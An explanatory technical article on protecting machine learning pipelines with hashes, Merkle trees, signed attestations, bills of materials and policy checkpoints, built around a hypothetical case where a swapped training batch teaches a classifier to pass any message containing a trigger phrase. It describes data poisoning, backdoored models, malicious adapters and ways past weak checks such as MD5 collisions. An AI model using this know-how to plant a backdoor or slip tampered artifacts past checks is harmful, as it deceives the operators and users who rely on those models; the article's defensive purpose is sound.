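# Integrity Metadata and Checkpoints Between the Stages of a Machine Learning Product Lifecycle

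## How does a compromise travel from one stage of a machine learning product to the next?

A machine learning model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a training program has adjusted until the model's outputs fit example data. A machine learning product (a spam filter, a translation service, a chatbot) wraps one or more models in ordinary software. Teams build these products in stages. One person gathers data, another cleans it, a training run turns the clean data into weights, and eventually a service answers users. A *stage* is a step that turns input artifacts into output artifacts. An *artifact* is anything a stage consumes or produces, such as a dataset, a script, a configuration file, a set of weights, a test report, or a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run).

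Each stage tends to take the output of the one before on trust. If someone has tampered with that output, the next stage builds on the damage and writes a new file with nothing visibly wrong with it, and the stage after that trusts the new file in turn. Integrity metadata and checkpoints are a defence against this. *Integrity metadata* are records that let a later stage check what an artifact is, where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. A *checkpoint* is a control at the boundary between two stages: it verifies those records and then releases, holds or rejects the artifact. Many engineers say "gate" instead. (Confusingly, people who train models also call a saved copy of the weights a checkpoint. That is a different thing.)

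### From raw data to a running service, and back

There is no agreed number of stages. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four, from design to operation. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, has six. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has 32, because it starts a new stage wherever different people get access, different artifacts are exposed, or the route of attack changes. It therefore separates fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on example answers from fine-tuning on rankings of the model's answers, since different people can corrupt the result: those who write the examples in the first case, and those who rank the answers in the second. Seven steps are enough to track how artifacts move.

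| Stage | What people do there | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Crawl websites, buy datasets, export logs | Raw data |
| Prepare | Filter, label, remove duplicates, split off a test set | Cleaned dataset |
| Train | Fit a new model to the dataset, or adjust an existing one | Weights and configuration |
| Evaluate | Run benchmarks and staged attacks | The same weights, plus an evaluation report |
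| Package | Compress the weights, convert formats, bundle software | Compressed weights, container image |
| Deploy | Load the package into a service | Outputs, usage logs, user ratings |
| Feed back | Choose logs and ratings to learn from | New raw data, which returns to the first stage |

Models often pass through a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models, between packaging and deployment. In practice, many products begin with a model downloaded from a hub.

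The last row leads back to the training data. Batzolis and colleagues warn that hostile user feedback can enter the data this way and carry a problem into the next version of the model. The NSA advises handling user feedback to the same security standards as training data.

### One altered batch

In a hypothetical product, a company collects raw data R, which consists of eight batches of customer messages, with each message labelled "harmful" or "harmless". A cleaning script turns R into a dataset D, and the company trains two models, M1 and M2, on D. M1 is too big for its purpose, so an engineer compresses it into Q1 by quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. Service S1 runs Q1, and service S2 runs M2.

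```
R --> D --> M1 --> Q1 --> S1
      |
      +---> M2 ---------> S2
```

Now an attacker replaces batch 6 of R with a version in which a few hundred messages containing an odd phrase are labelled "harmless". This is *poisoning*, which means altering training data, software or the model itself so that the resulting model misbehaves. Nobody at the company checks whether the batch has changed, and the cleaning script removes only duplicates and broken lines, so the altered messages go into D. Both training runs produce models that associate the phrase with the label. The testers notice nothing because ordinary messages rarely contain the phrase. If they also took their test set from R, some of the test answers may be wrong in the attacker's favour, and a poisoned model would score better for agreeing with them. The engineer compresses M1, both services go live, and anyone who types the phrase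 can get past either of them. Comparing S1 with S2 doesn't reveal the problem, because both services give the same wrong answer.

The damage need not survive every step. Cleaning might remove the bad messages, or the clean ones might outweigh them in training. Conversely, Batzolis and colleagues note that a model may look benign at full precision and behave differently once someone has compressed it by quantization. The swap therefore makes D, M1, M2, Q1, S1 and S2 suspect, and only tests can show which of them misbehave. Those six are the *descendants* of R, meaning every artifact built directly or indirectly from it, with each service counted as the package it runs. If the attacker had altered M1 instead, the descendants would be Q1 and S1, and S2 would be unaffected.

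### Why this is worse than a bad software library

Compromise spreads through ordinary software too, since a poisoned library reaches every program that includes it. But a corrupted data file usually makes an ordinary program give wrong answers about that data without changing the program itself. Models "learn their decision logic from data", according to the NSA guidance, so a change to that data also changes how they make decisions.

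No one can read a model's logic from its weights after training. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, divide artifacts into symbolic ones, such as scripts and container images, and trained ones, meaning weights and anything derived from them. A reviewer can compare two versions of a script line by line and ask about a strange line, but two versions of a model differ in millions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a malicious adapter, a small set of add-on weights, can change a model's behaviour while the base weights stay unchanged.

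With some care, engineers can make the same source code produce the same bytes every time, so an outsider can check a program for tampering by rebuilding it and comparing the results. This check is little help with a trained model. Graphics processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, so two untampered runs of the same training job can end with different weights, and a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

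Cesarano and Monperrus add that models have several parents. Most ordinary programs do too, because they link many libraries, although they say a program has only one. The difference seems to be that a linked library usually stays in the program, where a scanner can find it, whereas a model used to help build another leaves no identifiable piece of itself in the result. This happens when a team trains a small model to imitate a large one, or uses a model to decide which web pages are good enough to train on. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system that traces such relationships through public documentation. It recovered 1,060 dependencies across four well-documented model releases, in chains up to eight steps long. One release, Olmo 3, had hundreds of upstream artifacts, and in several cases the developers had not known about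 a dependency that ModSleuth found. ModSleuth can only find documented dependencies, so these figures are a lower bound.

These failures are also hard to notice. A mismatched software library typically produces an error message that identifies the cause, but a model that inherits a compromise from an earlier stage keeps returning plausible answers, and dashboards that track speed and error rates show no problem.

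A compromised model can also have many derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derived model as one that starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, quantized or merged; copying the design alone does not count. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as vulnerable. GitHub projects referred to 3,757 of them, across more than 5,000 code repositories. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned derivatives and appeared in over 1,200 deployed applications. One sentiment classifier, with 655,000 downloads, accounted for 24 derivatives and 82 applications, though only some of the 24 had inherited its unsafe file format.

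A flag is weaker evidence of compromise than an actual attack. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and reported five malicious models. The figures from Nguyen and colleagues therefore show how far a bad model could travel, but do not reliably indicate how many bad models there are. Their other finding is more relevant to checkpoints. Starting from 1,156 Python files, they extracted the recurring ways in which developers load these models and found no step among them that verified where a model had come from. Some of those developers may run such a check elsewhere, such as in a deployment system, where this method would miss it.

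### Who could have swapped batch 6?

Quite a few people could have, and a different set of people could have done equivalent damage further along.

An outsider has no account on any of the company's systems, so they mostly attack at the point where data is collected, by putting bad material where a crawler will find it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes one example. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who acquires an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. An outsider can also alter a file on its way to a hub or from the hub to a user.

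Insiders can tamper with the middle stages of the lifecycle. A labeller can mislabel data during preparation, and an engineer can replace the weights between the end of training and publication. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project on AI security practice, draws attention to this gap between training and publication. Insider attacks have already occurred, as when an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's internal models.

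Companies that rent computing give another party access to data preparation and training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design for recording the whole lifecycle, treats the compute provider as a possible attacker who could poison data during curation. It also mentions that a provider could save money by skipping part of the training that the customer paid for. The customer would then get a different model from the one ordered, even though the provider had no intention of adding a backdoor.

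The hub sits between packaging and everyone who downloads from it. A malicious or hacked hub can serve a different file, or pair a file with another model's signature. If it colludes with the compute provider, it can also pass bad inputs into a pipeline that the provider has agreed not to question.

Upstream suppliers who tamper with a component do so before the product's first stage begins. They may provide a dataset, a base model or a code library, and they may leave out some of their own inputs when they list them. Library maintainers are easily overlooked as suppliers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a representative stack of 48 open-source AI projects pulls in 11,508 packages, nearly all of which an operator never chose. Updates to such components often install automatically, without review.

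Finally, ordinary users of S1 can reach R. They cannot access any files, but if the company retrains on their ratings, those ratings become part of the next dataset.

### Hashes, trees, signatures and logs

The defence rests on a few pieces of cryptography, all of them older than the problem.

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, the *digest*. Changing any byte of the file changes the digest, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same digest. For example, under SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If the collector of R has recorded the digest of batch 6, the preparation stage can detect the swap by recomputing the digest and comparing it with the recorded one.

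A single digest of a large artifact shows that something in R has changed but not where, and the standard method has to work through the file from start to finish. Gan and Ghodsi report that this takes up to 26 seconds for a model of 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A *Merkle tree* deals with both problems. For eight batches b₁ to b₈, it starts with the digests hᵢ = H(bᵢ), where H is the hash function. Separate processors can compute these at the same time. The digests are then hashed in pairs, so that h₅ and h₆ give h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), and the results are paired and hashed again until a single value, the root, remains. A change to batch 6 alters h₆, h₅₆, h₅₆₇₈ and the root, but none of the other eleven values. Someone who holds the original tree can therefore start at the root and follow the differences down to the changed batch. Proving that a given batch 6 belongs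 to R requires the root and three other digests (h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄). For *n* batches, the number of other digests is about log₂ *n*, or 20 for a million.

None of this stops an attacker who replaces both the batch and its recorded digest. Detecting this requires a *digital signature*, which only the signer's private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. If the collector signs the root digest of R, an attacker can still compute a new root for the altered data but cannot sign it as the collector.

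An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact, bound to that artifact's digest. For example, the preparation team might sign the statement "cleaning script version 4 made D from R", with digests in place of the names. Such a statement is a piece of *provenance*, the record of which inputs, process and builder produced an artifact. Other attestations may give only a digest, or a property such as a test score. According to CoSAI, a consumer should first decide whether to trust the signer, then check the signature, and only then believe the contents. A signed statement can still be false, but the signature identifies who made it, so a false statement reduces future trust in that signer. The signer need not be a person. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes model signing with Sigstore, an open-source signing project, where the signature ties a model to the identity of the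 automated job that produced it.

A *transparency log* is an append-only shared record that lets others detect any later change to an entry. If the collector quietly issues a second, different signed root for R next month, the first will still be in the log and the two won't match. Without a log, someone who controls the collector's key could change past records and show different versions to different people.

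### Locating and containing

The records help a team locate a compromise and contain it. When a service misbehaves, the team can trace back through its ancestors to the first artifact that went wrong, then find and stop all of that artifact's descendants. Cesarano and Monperrus call the underlying property traceability, and require that one can list and verify every ancestor and descendant. This is a practical need. When researchers found abuse images in the image dataset LAION-5B in 2023, no software connected the dataset to the models trained on it.

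Both jobs depend on each stage verifying its inputs before it starts and signing a record of its inputs, process and outputs when it ends. Stokes, England and Kane of Microsoft Research set out much of this in 2021 in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. They called for checking the signature and then recomputing the hashes before using any dataset, program or model, and observed that the records form a graph that one can trace in either direction. CoSAI wants artifacts signed as soon as they exist and verified immediately before use, because these checks miss any change made before signing or after verification.

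If the company had followed the rule, the preparation stage would have recomputed the root of R, found that it didn't match the signed value, traced the mismatch down the tree to batch 6, and stopped. D would never have been created, so nothing downstream would have needed cleaning up.

That works if the swap happened after the collector signed. If the attacker planted the messages on a website before collection, the digest and the signature are both correct. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, notes that hashes and signatures verify data against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. The records still help in that case. Once somebody notices S2 letting the odd phrase through, they can trace its provenance back through M2 to D and R, then forward from D to S1, which nobody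 had yet suspected.

The trail from D leads to S1 only if every stage between them has kept its record. If the engineer who compressed M1 wrote nothing down, the trail ends at M1, and the company withdraws S2 but leaves S1 running. Batzolis and colleagues found that no outside mechanism checks whether the data team's records are complete before model developers rely on them.

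## What should each stage record about its inputs and outputs?

The engineer who compressed M1 into Q1 could have continued the trail with a short signed note giving the digests of M1 and Q1 and the name and settings of the compression tool. Most stages have to record more, because more things affect their output. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system for recording software builds and sorts what matters about a build into inputs, process, environment and outputs. The record has to cover more than source code because the compiler, libraries and operating system also affect the resulting bytes. In machine learning, the list also includes data and random numbers, because they affect the weights.

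### The fields at each stage

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, offer a checklist of twelve claims, six about training and six about release. Theirs is a position paper with planned experiments and no results yet, so nobody has shown that these twelve are the right ones. They are at least concrete. For M1, the training claims would look like this:

| Training claim | What the record for M1 contains |
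|---|---|
| Data lineage | Version and digest of D, and the rule for sampling from it |
| Code lineage | Training script, its exact commit (saved version), configuration |
| Dependencies and environment | Exact library versions, digest of the container image |
| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds |
| Compute context | Type of graphics processor, driver and toolchain versions |
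| Run metadata | Start and end times, checksum of the training log, digest of M1 |

Hyperparameters are settings people choose before training starts. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same shuffling of the data. The sampling rule is easy to forget, but the record needs it because the digest of D doesn't show whether the run used all of D, or used batch 6 five times as often as the rest.

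Tan and colleagues record the seeds and the compute context as hashes. A company can then keep the values private and prove them later. An investigator who needs the seed still has to get it from the company, so somebody must keep the original. (Hashing also hides little when a value is easy to guess. Anyone can hash all four billion 32-bit seeds and look for the match, unless the company mixed in some secret random data first.)

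The release claims are for whoever loads the model next. For Q1 they might be:

| Release claim | What the record for Q1 contains |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, digest and, optionally, the signer |
| Format | Weights in a data-only format, no pickle files |
| Embedded code | No custom code, converters or loaders |
| Static scans | Results of malware scans, with the scanners' versions |
| Evaluation | Results of basic tests, with their hashes |
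| Deployment requirements | Graphics processor, read access to one folder, no outbound network access |

Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. The scanner's version matters because an old scanner may miss newer malware. The last row can serve as a contract. If it lists no need for network access for Q1, the company can block that access and treat any attempt to connect as a warning sign.

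This scheme covers collection and preparation in only one line, under data lineage, which would be too little detail for the company in the example. Its collector should record the source, arrival time, and digest of each batch of R. The preparation team should record the digests of R and D, the commit of the cleaning script, the filter settings, who applied the labels, and how it split off the test set. If the team used another model to label or filter messages, that model is also an input, and the team should record its digest too.

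Evaluation also needs more than the basic checks in the release list. A score means little without digests of the exact weights and the test set, along with the test code and its settings. If the test set's provenance is also recorded, an investigator could see that the test messages behind M1's good score came from R, which was also the source of the poison.

For packaging, the engineer's short note is nearly enough, but it should also include the tool's version. Some quantization methods use a small sample of data to decide how to round the weights, and that sample is another input to record. At deployment, the operator should record the running package's digest, its configuration, and the permissions it received. The team that feeds logs back should record which version of the service produced each log and the rule for choosing logs. Without the version, nobody could later remove the logs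 of a compromised Q1 from the next dataset.

### The layers of a signed record

The simplest way to vouch for M1 would be to sign its digest and nothing else. SLSA's *Software attestations* explains why this falls short. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for protecting software as it moves from source code to user.) A bare signature carries a single bit of meaning, and signer and verifier have to agree separately on what it means. It could mean "we made this" or "this passed our tests", and a team that wants to express both needs two sets of keys. An attestation puts the meaning into the signed text, so one set of keys is enough. It has several layers:

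```
bundle:         certificate, log entry, proof of inclusion
  envelope:     signature over the statement
    statement:  digest of M1, type of predicate
      predicate:  inputs and process that produced M1
```

The two inner layers usually follow in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines the *subject* as the set of artifacts that a statement applies to, with at least one digest for each. The *predicate* contains the claim, and the *predicate type* identifies the predicate's format.

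Software matches the subject by digest alone. Names are optional, so renaming M1 doesn't break its record. A subject may carry digests from several hash functions, and two sets of digests match if any one entry matches. With MD5, an old hash function, attackers can construct two different files that have the same digest. If a record lists both a SHA-256 and an MD5 digest, an attacker could obtain the record for a harmless file and then present a harmful one with the same MD5 digest, and a verifier that accepted MD5 would find a match. The producer and consumer therefore have to agree beforehand on which hash functions to accept.

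The envelope joins the statement and its signature in one file. The bundle wraps the envelope and adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists three options for this material: a public key, a chain of certificates or, with Sigstore's own method, a certificate and the details of a log entry.

Sigstore avoids long-lived signing keys because they leak, and anyone holding a leaked key can sign malicious files. According to Sigstore, the training job presents a login token to a certificate authority, a service that vouches for identities. The authority issues a certificate that names the job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, and the job stores a proof of inclusion alongside the model. Anyone can check the signature after the certificate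 expires because the log entry carries a timestamp. If someone at the company reads the log, it should also expose an insider who signs an unapproved model in the company's name.

### A record for training M1 on D

The following statement uses the SLSA provenance format, with shortened digests. A real record uses web addresses in the two type fields and to identify the build type and builder.

```
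{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "M1", "digest": {"sha256": "7e1b..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "train-classifier v2",
      "externalParameters": {
        "config": "train.yaml",
        "seed": "8314"
      },
      "internalParameters": {"gpu": "A100"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
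        {"name": "D", "digest": {"sha256": "c90f..."}},
        {"name": "attestation for D",
         "digest": {"sha256": "41d8..."}},
        {"name": "training code",
         "digest": {"gitCommit": "a83e..."}},
        {"name": "train.yaml", "digest": {"sha256": "5b77..."}},
        {"name": "container image",
         "digest": {"sha256": "05b2..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "training-cluster-1"},
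      "metadata": {
        "startedOn": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-02T17:40:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training log", "digest": {"sha256": "e6aa..."}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

All six training claims can be recorded here. The sampling rule has no field of its own, so the team would put it in `train.yaml` with the optimizer and the learning rate.

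The build type identifies a template that defines how to run the process and interpret its parameters. SLSA divides the parameters by who controls them. Users of the training platform can set the external parameters, which SLSA treats as untrusted and later stages must check. It recommends keeping them few, for instance by moving settings into a file and recording the file's digest, as the example does with `train.yaml`. The platform sets the internal parameters, which are optional and mainly useful for debugging or investigating incidents. Later stages don't have to verify these, because anyone who accepts the record already trusts the platform.

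The builder field identifies what a consumer has to trust. The identifier `training-cluster-1` covers the software, the hardware and the people who could interfere with the run or its record. A consumer should accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for its own build service but not for Google's.

The dependency list is the weakest part of the record. It should name every artifact that the process fetched, including files that a script downloads while running. However, SLSA requires only best effort for this list, even at its strictest current level. Training scripts often download a base model or a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process) at start-up. If the platform doesn't detect the download, the record for M1 will look complete but omit an input.

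Even a complete list would not establish the quality of the inputs. SLSA does not cover producers who deliberately make malicious software, and the level it assigns to an artifact does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. M1 could therefore have a perfect record even if D were poisoned.

### Models made of many files

The example treats M1 as a single file, but a large model is usually a folder with several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. Red Hat notes that signing each file separately lets people mix and match signed files. Someone could combine this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole folder as one blob prevents this, but then a user who needs only one file has to download and check everything.

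The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) is a compromise between the two. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a manifest, which lists every file with its digest, and a single signature over the whole manifest. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't need to change or repackage the model. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk, and compares them with the manifest. When Red Hat tried this on one of IBM's Granite models, verification succeeded at first and failed after the tester deleted the configuration file.

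Software can also compute one root digest for the model from the file list, and other records can use that digest as their subject. The layout of the statement has changed. Red Hat's post of April 2025 shows each file as a subject, whereas Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, which covers a later version of the signing library, puts the file list in the predicate. Verification software has to identify which layout a statement uses.

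Maruseac and colleagues want to add training data sources, model version, hardware and compliance details to OMS signatures. ralphbean, a contributor to the project, disagrees in *OMS model signature and other attestations* and would leave everything except the files' integrity to separate attestations. The case for separation seems stronger, because facts about a model come from different people at different times. In ralphbean's example in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, the producer signs the model and adds provenance and a list of components. Later, a company's security team adds a summary of its checks, and a quality team adds test results. Each statement has the model's root digest as its subject, so teams can add more without signing the model again.

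The drawback is that someone can delete an unwelcome attestation without breaking the model's signature. ralphbean replies that consumers should require the attestations they care about, from the signers they trust. The checkpoint's policy would have to enforce that requirement.

### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components in a product. For AI, it can also list training datasets and base models. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

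CycloneDX and SPDX are two formats for such inventories. Tan and colleagues write their release claims as a CycloneDX document and attach the scan reports and signatures as evidence. SPDX is an international standard. CoSAI considered using it for the file list of a signed model but found that it does more than a signature needs. Governments have begun to specify what an inventory should contain. A G7 working group published minimum elements for AI in May 2026, grouped into seven clusters according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) states that the general minimum elements for all software, revised the same year, also apply to AI software.

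An inventory is most useful when a library or a dataset turns out to be compromised, because a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains it. But an inventory can include only what its author knew about, and Adhikesaven and colleagues found that even careful developers had missed some of the models their own depended on. It also may not show how the parts were combined, so M1 and M2 could have identical bills of materials and still be very different models.

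A company that wants the full picture needs several of these records together:

| Record | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Are these the files that the signer released? | How the signer made them |
| SLSA provenance | Which inputs, process and platform produced this? | Unnoticed inputs, and whether the known ones were sound |
| Bill of materials | Which components does this contain or depend on? | Whether the list is complete, and how the parts combine |
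| Test attestation | How did these exact weights score on this test? | Behaviour that the test did not cover |

### Chaining the records

The record for M1 contains the digest of D, which already links it to D's own record and, through that, to R. But the digest alone doesn't show which statement about D the training team relied on. Several people can sign statements about the same D, and those statements may disagree. One might correctly list R as the source, while another, signed later with a stolen key, might list a dataset with a better reputation.

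This is why the example has an entry called "attestation for D". (SLSA has no special field for it, but an attestation is a file like any other and can go in the list of dependencies.) Write H for the hash function and A(X) for the signed attestation about artifact X:

```
A(R)  contains  H(R)
A(D)  contains  H(D),  H(R),  H(A(R))
A(M1) contains  H(M1), H(D),  H(A(D))
A(Q1) contains  H(Q1), H(M1), H(A(M1))
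```

Suppose an attacker steals the collector's key and rewrites A(R). The digest of A(R) no longer matches the value in A(D), so the attacker would also have to rewrite A(D), then A(M1), then A(Q1), each of which needs a different stage's key. A customer who holds a genuine A(Q1) can therefore accept the older records from anyone, even an untrusted website, and check them link by link. Each record stores only one digest for each parent artifact, which takes 32 bytes with SHA-256, however long the history gets.

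CoSAI calls this signature chaining and ranks it second of three maturity levels, above signing single models and below full provenance with automated policy. CoSAI expects breaks in the chain, since many suppliers sign their models but publish no attestations about what went into them. A company that builds on such a model can verify its history only as far back as the supplier's signature. No one can recover a lost file from its digest, so each stage has to store its records for as long as anyone may need to trace them.

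The link must point to one finished attestation. Some teams keep all of a model's attestations in a single file and add new lines as they arrive. ralphbean points out that if the model's signature covered that file, adding a later scan result would invalidate the signature. A link to the whole file would become invalid in the same way. Links also refer only to earlier attestations, so if someone publishes a warning about D after M1 is trained, A(M1) won't include it, and the company has to look for such warnings separately.

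### The cost of hashing

All of this depends on computing digests, once to sign and again at every verification. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, hashing is likely to be the slowest part of both, and the time it takes is proportional to the size of the model. The model that took up to 26 seconds in Gan and Ghodsi's measurements is 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes, and a team that has to wait that long before each load will be tempted to skip the check.

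Splitting the files makes hashing much faster. Sigstore's library can cut them into one-gigabyte pieces and hash the pieces in parallel, though this makes the manifest longer. Sentry, the system that Gan and Ghodsi built, does the hashing on the graphics processor (GPU), where the model has to be loaded anyway. Some hardware can now load the model there from storage without going through the main processor. Hashing in GPU memory also checks the copy that is about to run, so it would detect a change made on disk after an earlier check.

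Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Many small threads each hash one block, and further threads combine the digests into a Merkle tree. Because a model's layers are scattered across GPU memory, Gan and Ghodsi tried copying them all into one continuous region before hashing, which took another 8.6 gigabytes of memory for their largest model. Hashing each layer separately needed only 54 megabytes extra but was usually slowest. A lookup table that directs each thread to its own block, wherever the layer is in memory, gave the best results and also needed 54 megabytes extra.

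With the lookup table, Sentry was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, the default in Sigstore's library, it was up to 30 times faster on the main test machine, because ordinary CPUs have special instructions for that function, and up to 52 times faster on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The baseline was a plain Sigstore set-up, and hashing pieces in parallel on a many-core CPU would probably narrow the gap.

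Hashing a model layer by layer is slow, but fine-tuning often changes only some layers, and a digest for each lets anyone confirm that the rest stayed the same. For a model with 932 layers, the signed record grows from 558 bytes to 294 kilobytes, and signing takes 38 milliseconds instead of 9.

Datasets raise a different problem, because training programs shuffle them. A Merkle tree gives a different root when the blocks come in a different order. For data, Sentry therefore uses a *lattice hash*, which adds the digests of the data points together:

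LtHash(x₁, …, xₖ) = h(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) mod *q*

Here h turns each data point into a digest, a row of 32 numbers. The addition goes column by column, and *q* is 2¹⁶, so any carry beyond 16 bits disappears. With rows of two numbers and *q* = 10, for example, (3, 9) and (4, 5) add up to (7, 4). The order of addition doesn't affect the total, so Sentry can add the digests as the shuffled batches arrive. To remove a data point from the dataset, one subtracts its digest from the total. If the data came from several suppliers, Sentry keeps a running total for each and compares it at the end with the total that the supplier signed.

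In the tests with small batches, these checks took 13% of the data-loading time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset, compared with 41% and 76% on the main processor. Increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 raised the overhead of the checks by only 15%.

The sum is complete only after a full pass through the data, and by then the model has already trained on any bad batch. A company that wants to catch the problem before training has to make a separate pass first. Otherwise, it must discard the weights if the totals don't match. The total doesn't depend on the order of the data, so the record must also include the seed and the sampling rule. A sum also gives an attacker more freedom than a tree does, because they can vary many data points at once and search for a combination that gives the right total. Longer digests make that search harder, and Sentry's 64 bytes look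 short for this purpose.

Sentry runs only on Nvidia's GPUs, and its largest test model had 1.6 billion weights, so its speed on models hundreds of times larger is an extrapolation. Its tree digests were identical on four types of GPU, and ordinary processors can compute them too, so a supplier and a customer don't need the same hardware. A tree over 8,192-byte blocks and a plain SHA-256 pass give different digests for the same weights, so both parties have to use the same method, and the record has to name the hash function, the block size and the way of combining the results.

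## How does a checkpoint decide whether an artifact may pass?

A checkpoint works from the artifact, the signed records that come with it, and a *policy*: the written rules on what evidence an artifact needs, from whom, and how recent. Software can apply the policy as a series of checks:

```
1. Policy      Did its owner sign it, and is it still in force?
2. Digest      Hash the artifact. Find the record for that digest,
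               and through it the records of its ancestors.
3. Signature   Discard records whose signature doesn't verify.
4. Signer      Discard records whose signer may not sign for that step.
5. Steps       Does every required step have a record, and did each
               step start from the output of the right earlier step?
6. Content     Do the claims in the records satisfy the rules?
7. Decision    Allow, quarantine or block. Log the reason.
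```

Checks 3 and 4 are separate because a signature can be genuine but come from the wrong person. The engineer who compresses M1 also has a signing key and could use it to sign a false training record. SLSA's *Build*, the part of the specification on verifying artifacts, recommends that a verifier also set a maximum trust level for each pair of signer and builder it accepts. For example, a verifier may trust a builder only to level 2 even if the builder claims level 3.

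The content check requires a set of expected values for the record. SLSA recommends comparing the build type and external parameters with these values and rejecting any parameter the verifier doesn't recognise. M1's record has two external parameters, a configuration file and a seed. The company might accept any seed but only `train.yaml` as the configuration, and a record with a third parameter called `extra_data` would fail. The expected values can come from the producer or the source repository. A verifier can also accept the first version it sees and raise an alert when a later one differs. This is easy to set up, but if an attacker got in before the first version, the verifier will accept the attacker's values and raise an alert when someone corrects them.

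Content rules can refuse an artifact even when all its signatures are valid. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster of machines that loads a model only if its signed bill of materials declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. The cluster refused a model under a different licence, although the operator had signed it with the key that the cluster trusts. Each rule verifies the signature on the bill of materials before reading it, so a model without a signed bill of materials gets a clear refusal instead of a software error.

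### The owner's plan of steps

Check 5 needs a list of required steps that an attacker can't edit. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) calls this list a *layout*, which the project owner writes and signs. It contains an expiry date, the public keys of everyone who will sign for a step, and a definition of each step. Each definition includes who may sign, how many of them must sign, the expected command, and rules about inputs and outputs. A layout can also include inspections, which are commands that the verifier runs on the finished product, for instance to look for extra files in an archive. Inspections run only after the records have passed, so that the verifier doesn't run commands on a file of unknown origin.

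The company's layout for M1 might have five steps:

| Step | Who may sign | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Collector | None | R |
| Review | Two engineers, both required | None | Scripts, `train.yaml`, container image |
| Prepare | Preparation team | R from collect, cleaning script from review | D, test set |
| Train | `training-cluster-1` | D from prepare, the rest from review | M1 |
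| Evaluate | Evaluation team | M1 from train, test set from prepare | Evaluation report |

In in-toto's rule language, the rules for the training step would look roughly like this:

```
inputs:   MATCH D           WITH PRODUCTS FROM prepare
          MATCH train.py    WITH PRODUCTS FROM review
          MATCH train.yaml  WITH PRODUCTS FROM review
          MATCH image       WITH PRODUCTS FROM review
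          DISALLOW *
outputs:  CREATE M1
          DISALLOW *
```

A MATCH rule requires the digest of D that the training cluster recorded as an input to equal the digest that the preparation team recorded as an output. DISALLOW * rejects everything that the earlier rules didn't cover. The owner has to write that line because, as in-toto's *Getting started* explains, the framework permits any file that no rule forbids. Without it, somebody could add a second dataset to the training run and the checkpoint would still let M1 through.

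If a step requires two signers, both have to do it and report the same result. This suits review and would also suit preparation, because two machines can run the same cleaning script and get the same D. It works poorly for training, because two signers can both do the step correctly and get different weights.

Layouts of this kind work with in-toto's own record format, but the record for M1 uses SLSA's. A guest post on SLSA's blog (SLSA, 2025) describes a newer kind of in-toto policy that applies similar rules across different types of attestation. Its demonstration joins three records for a JavaScript package, one each for the source code, the build, and the release.

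### Running the checks on M1

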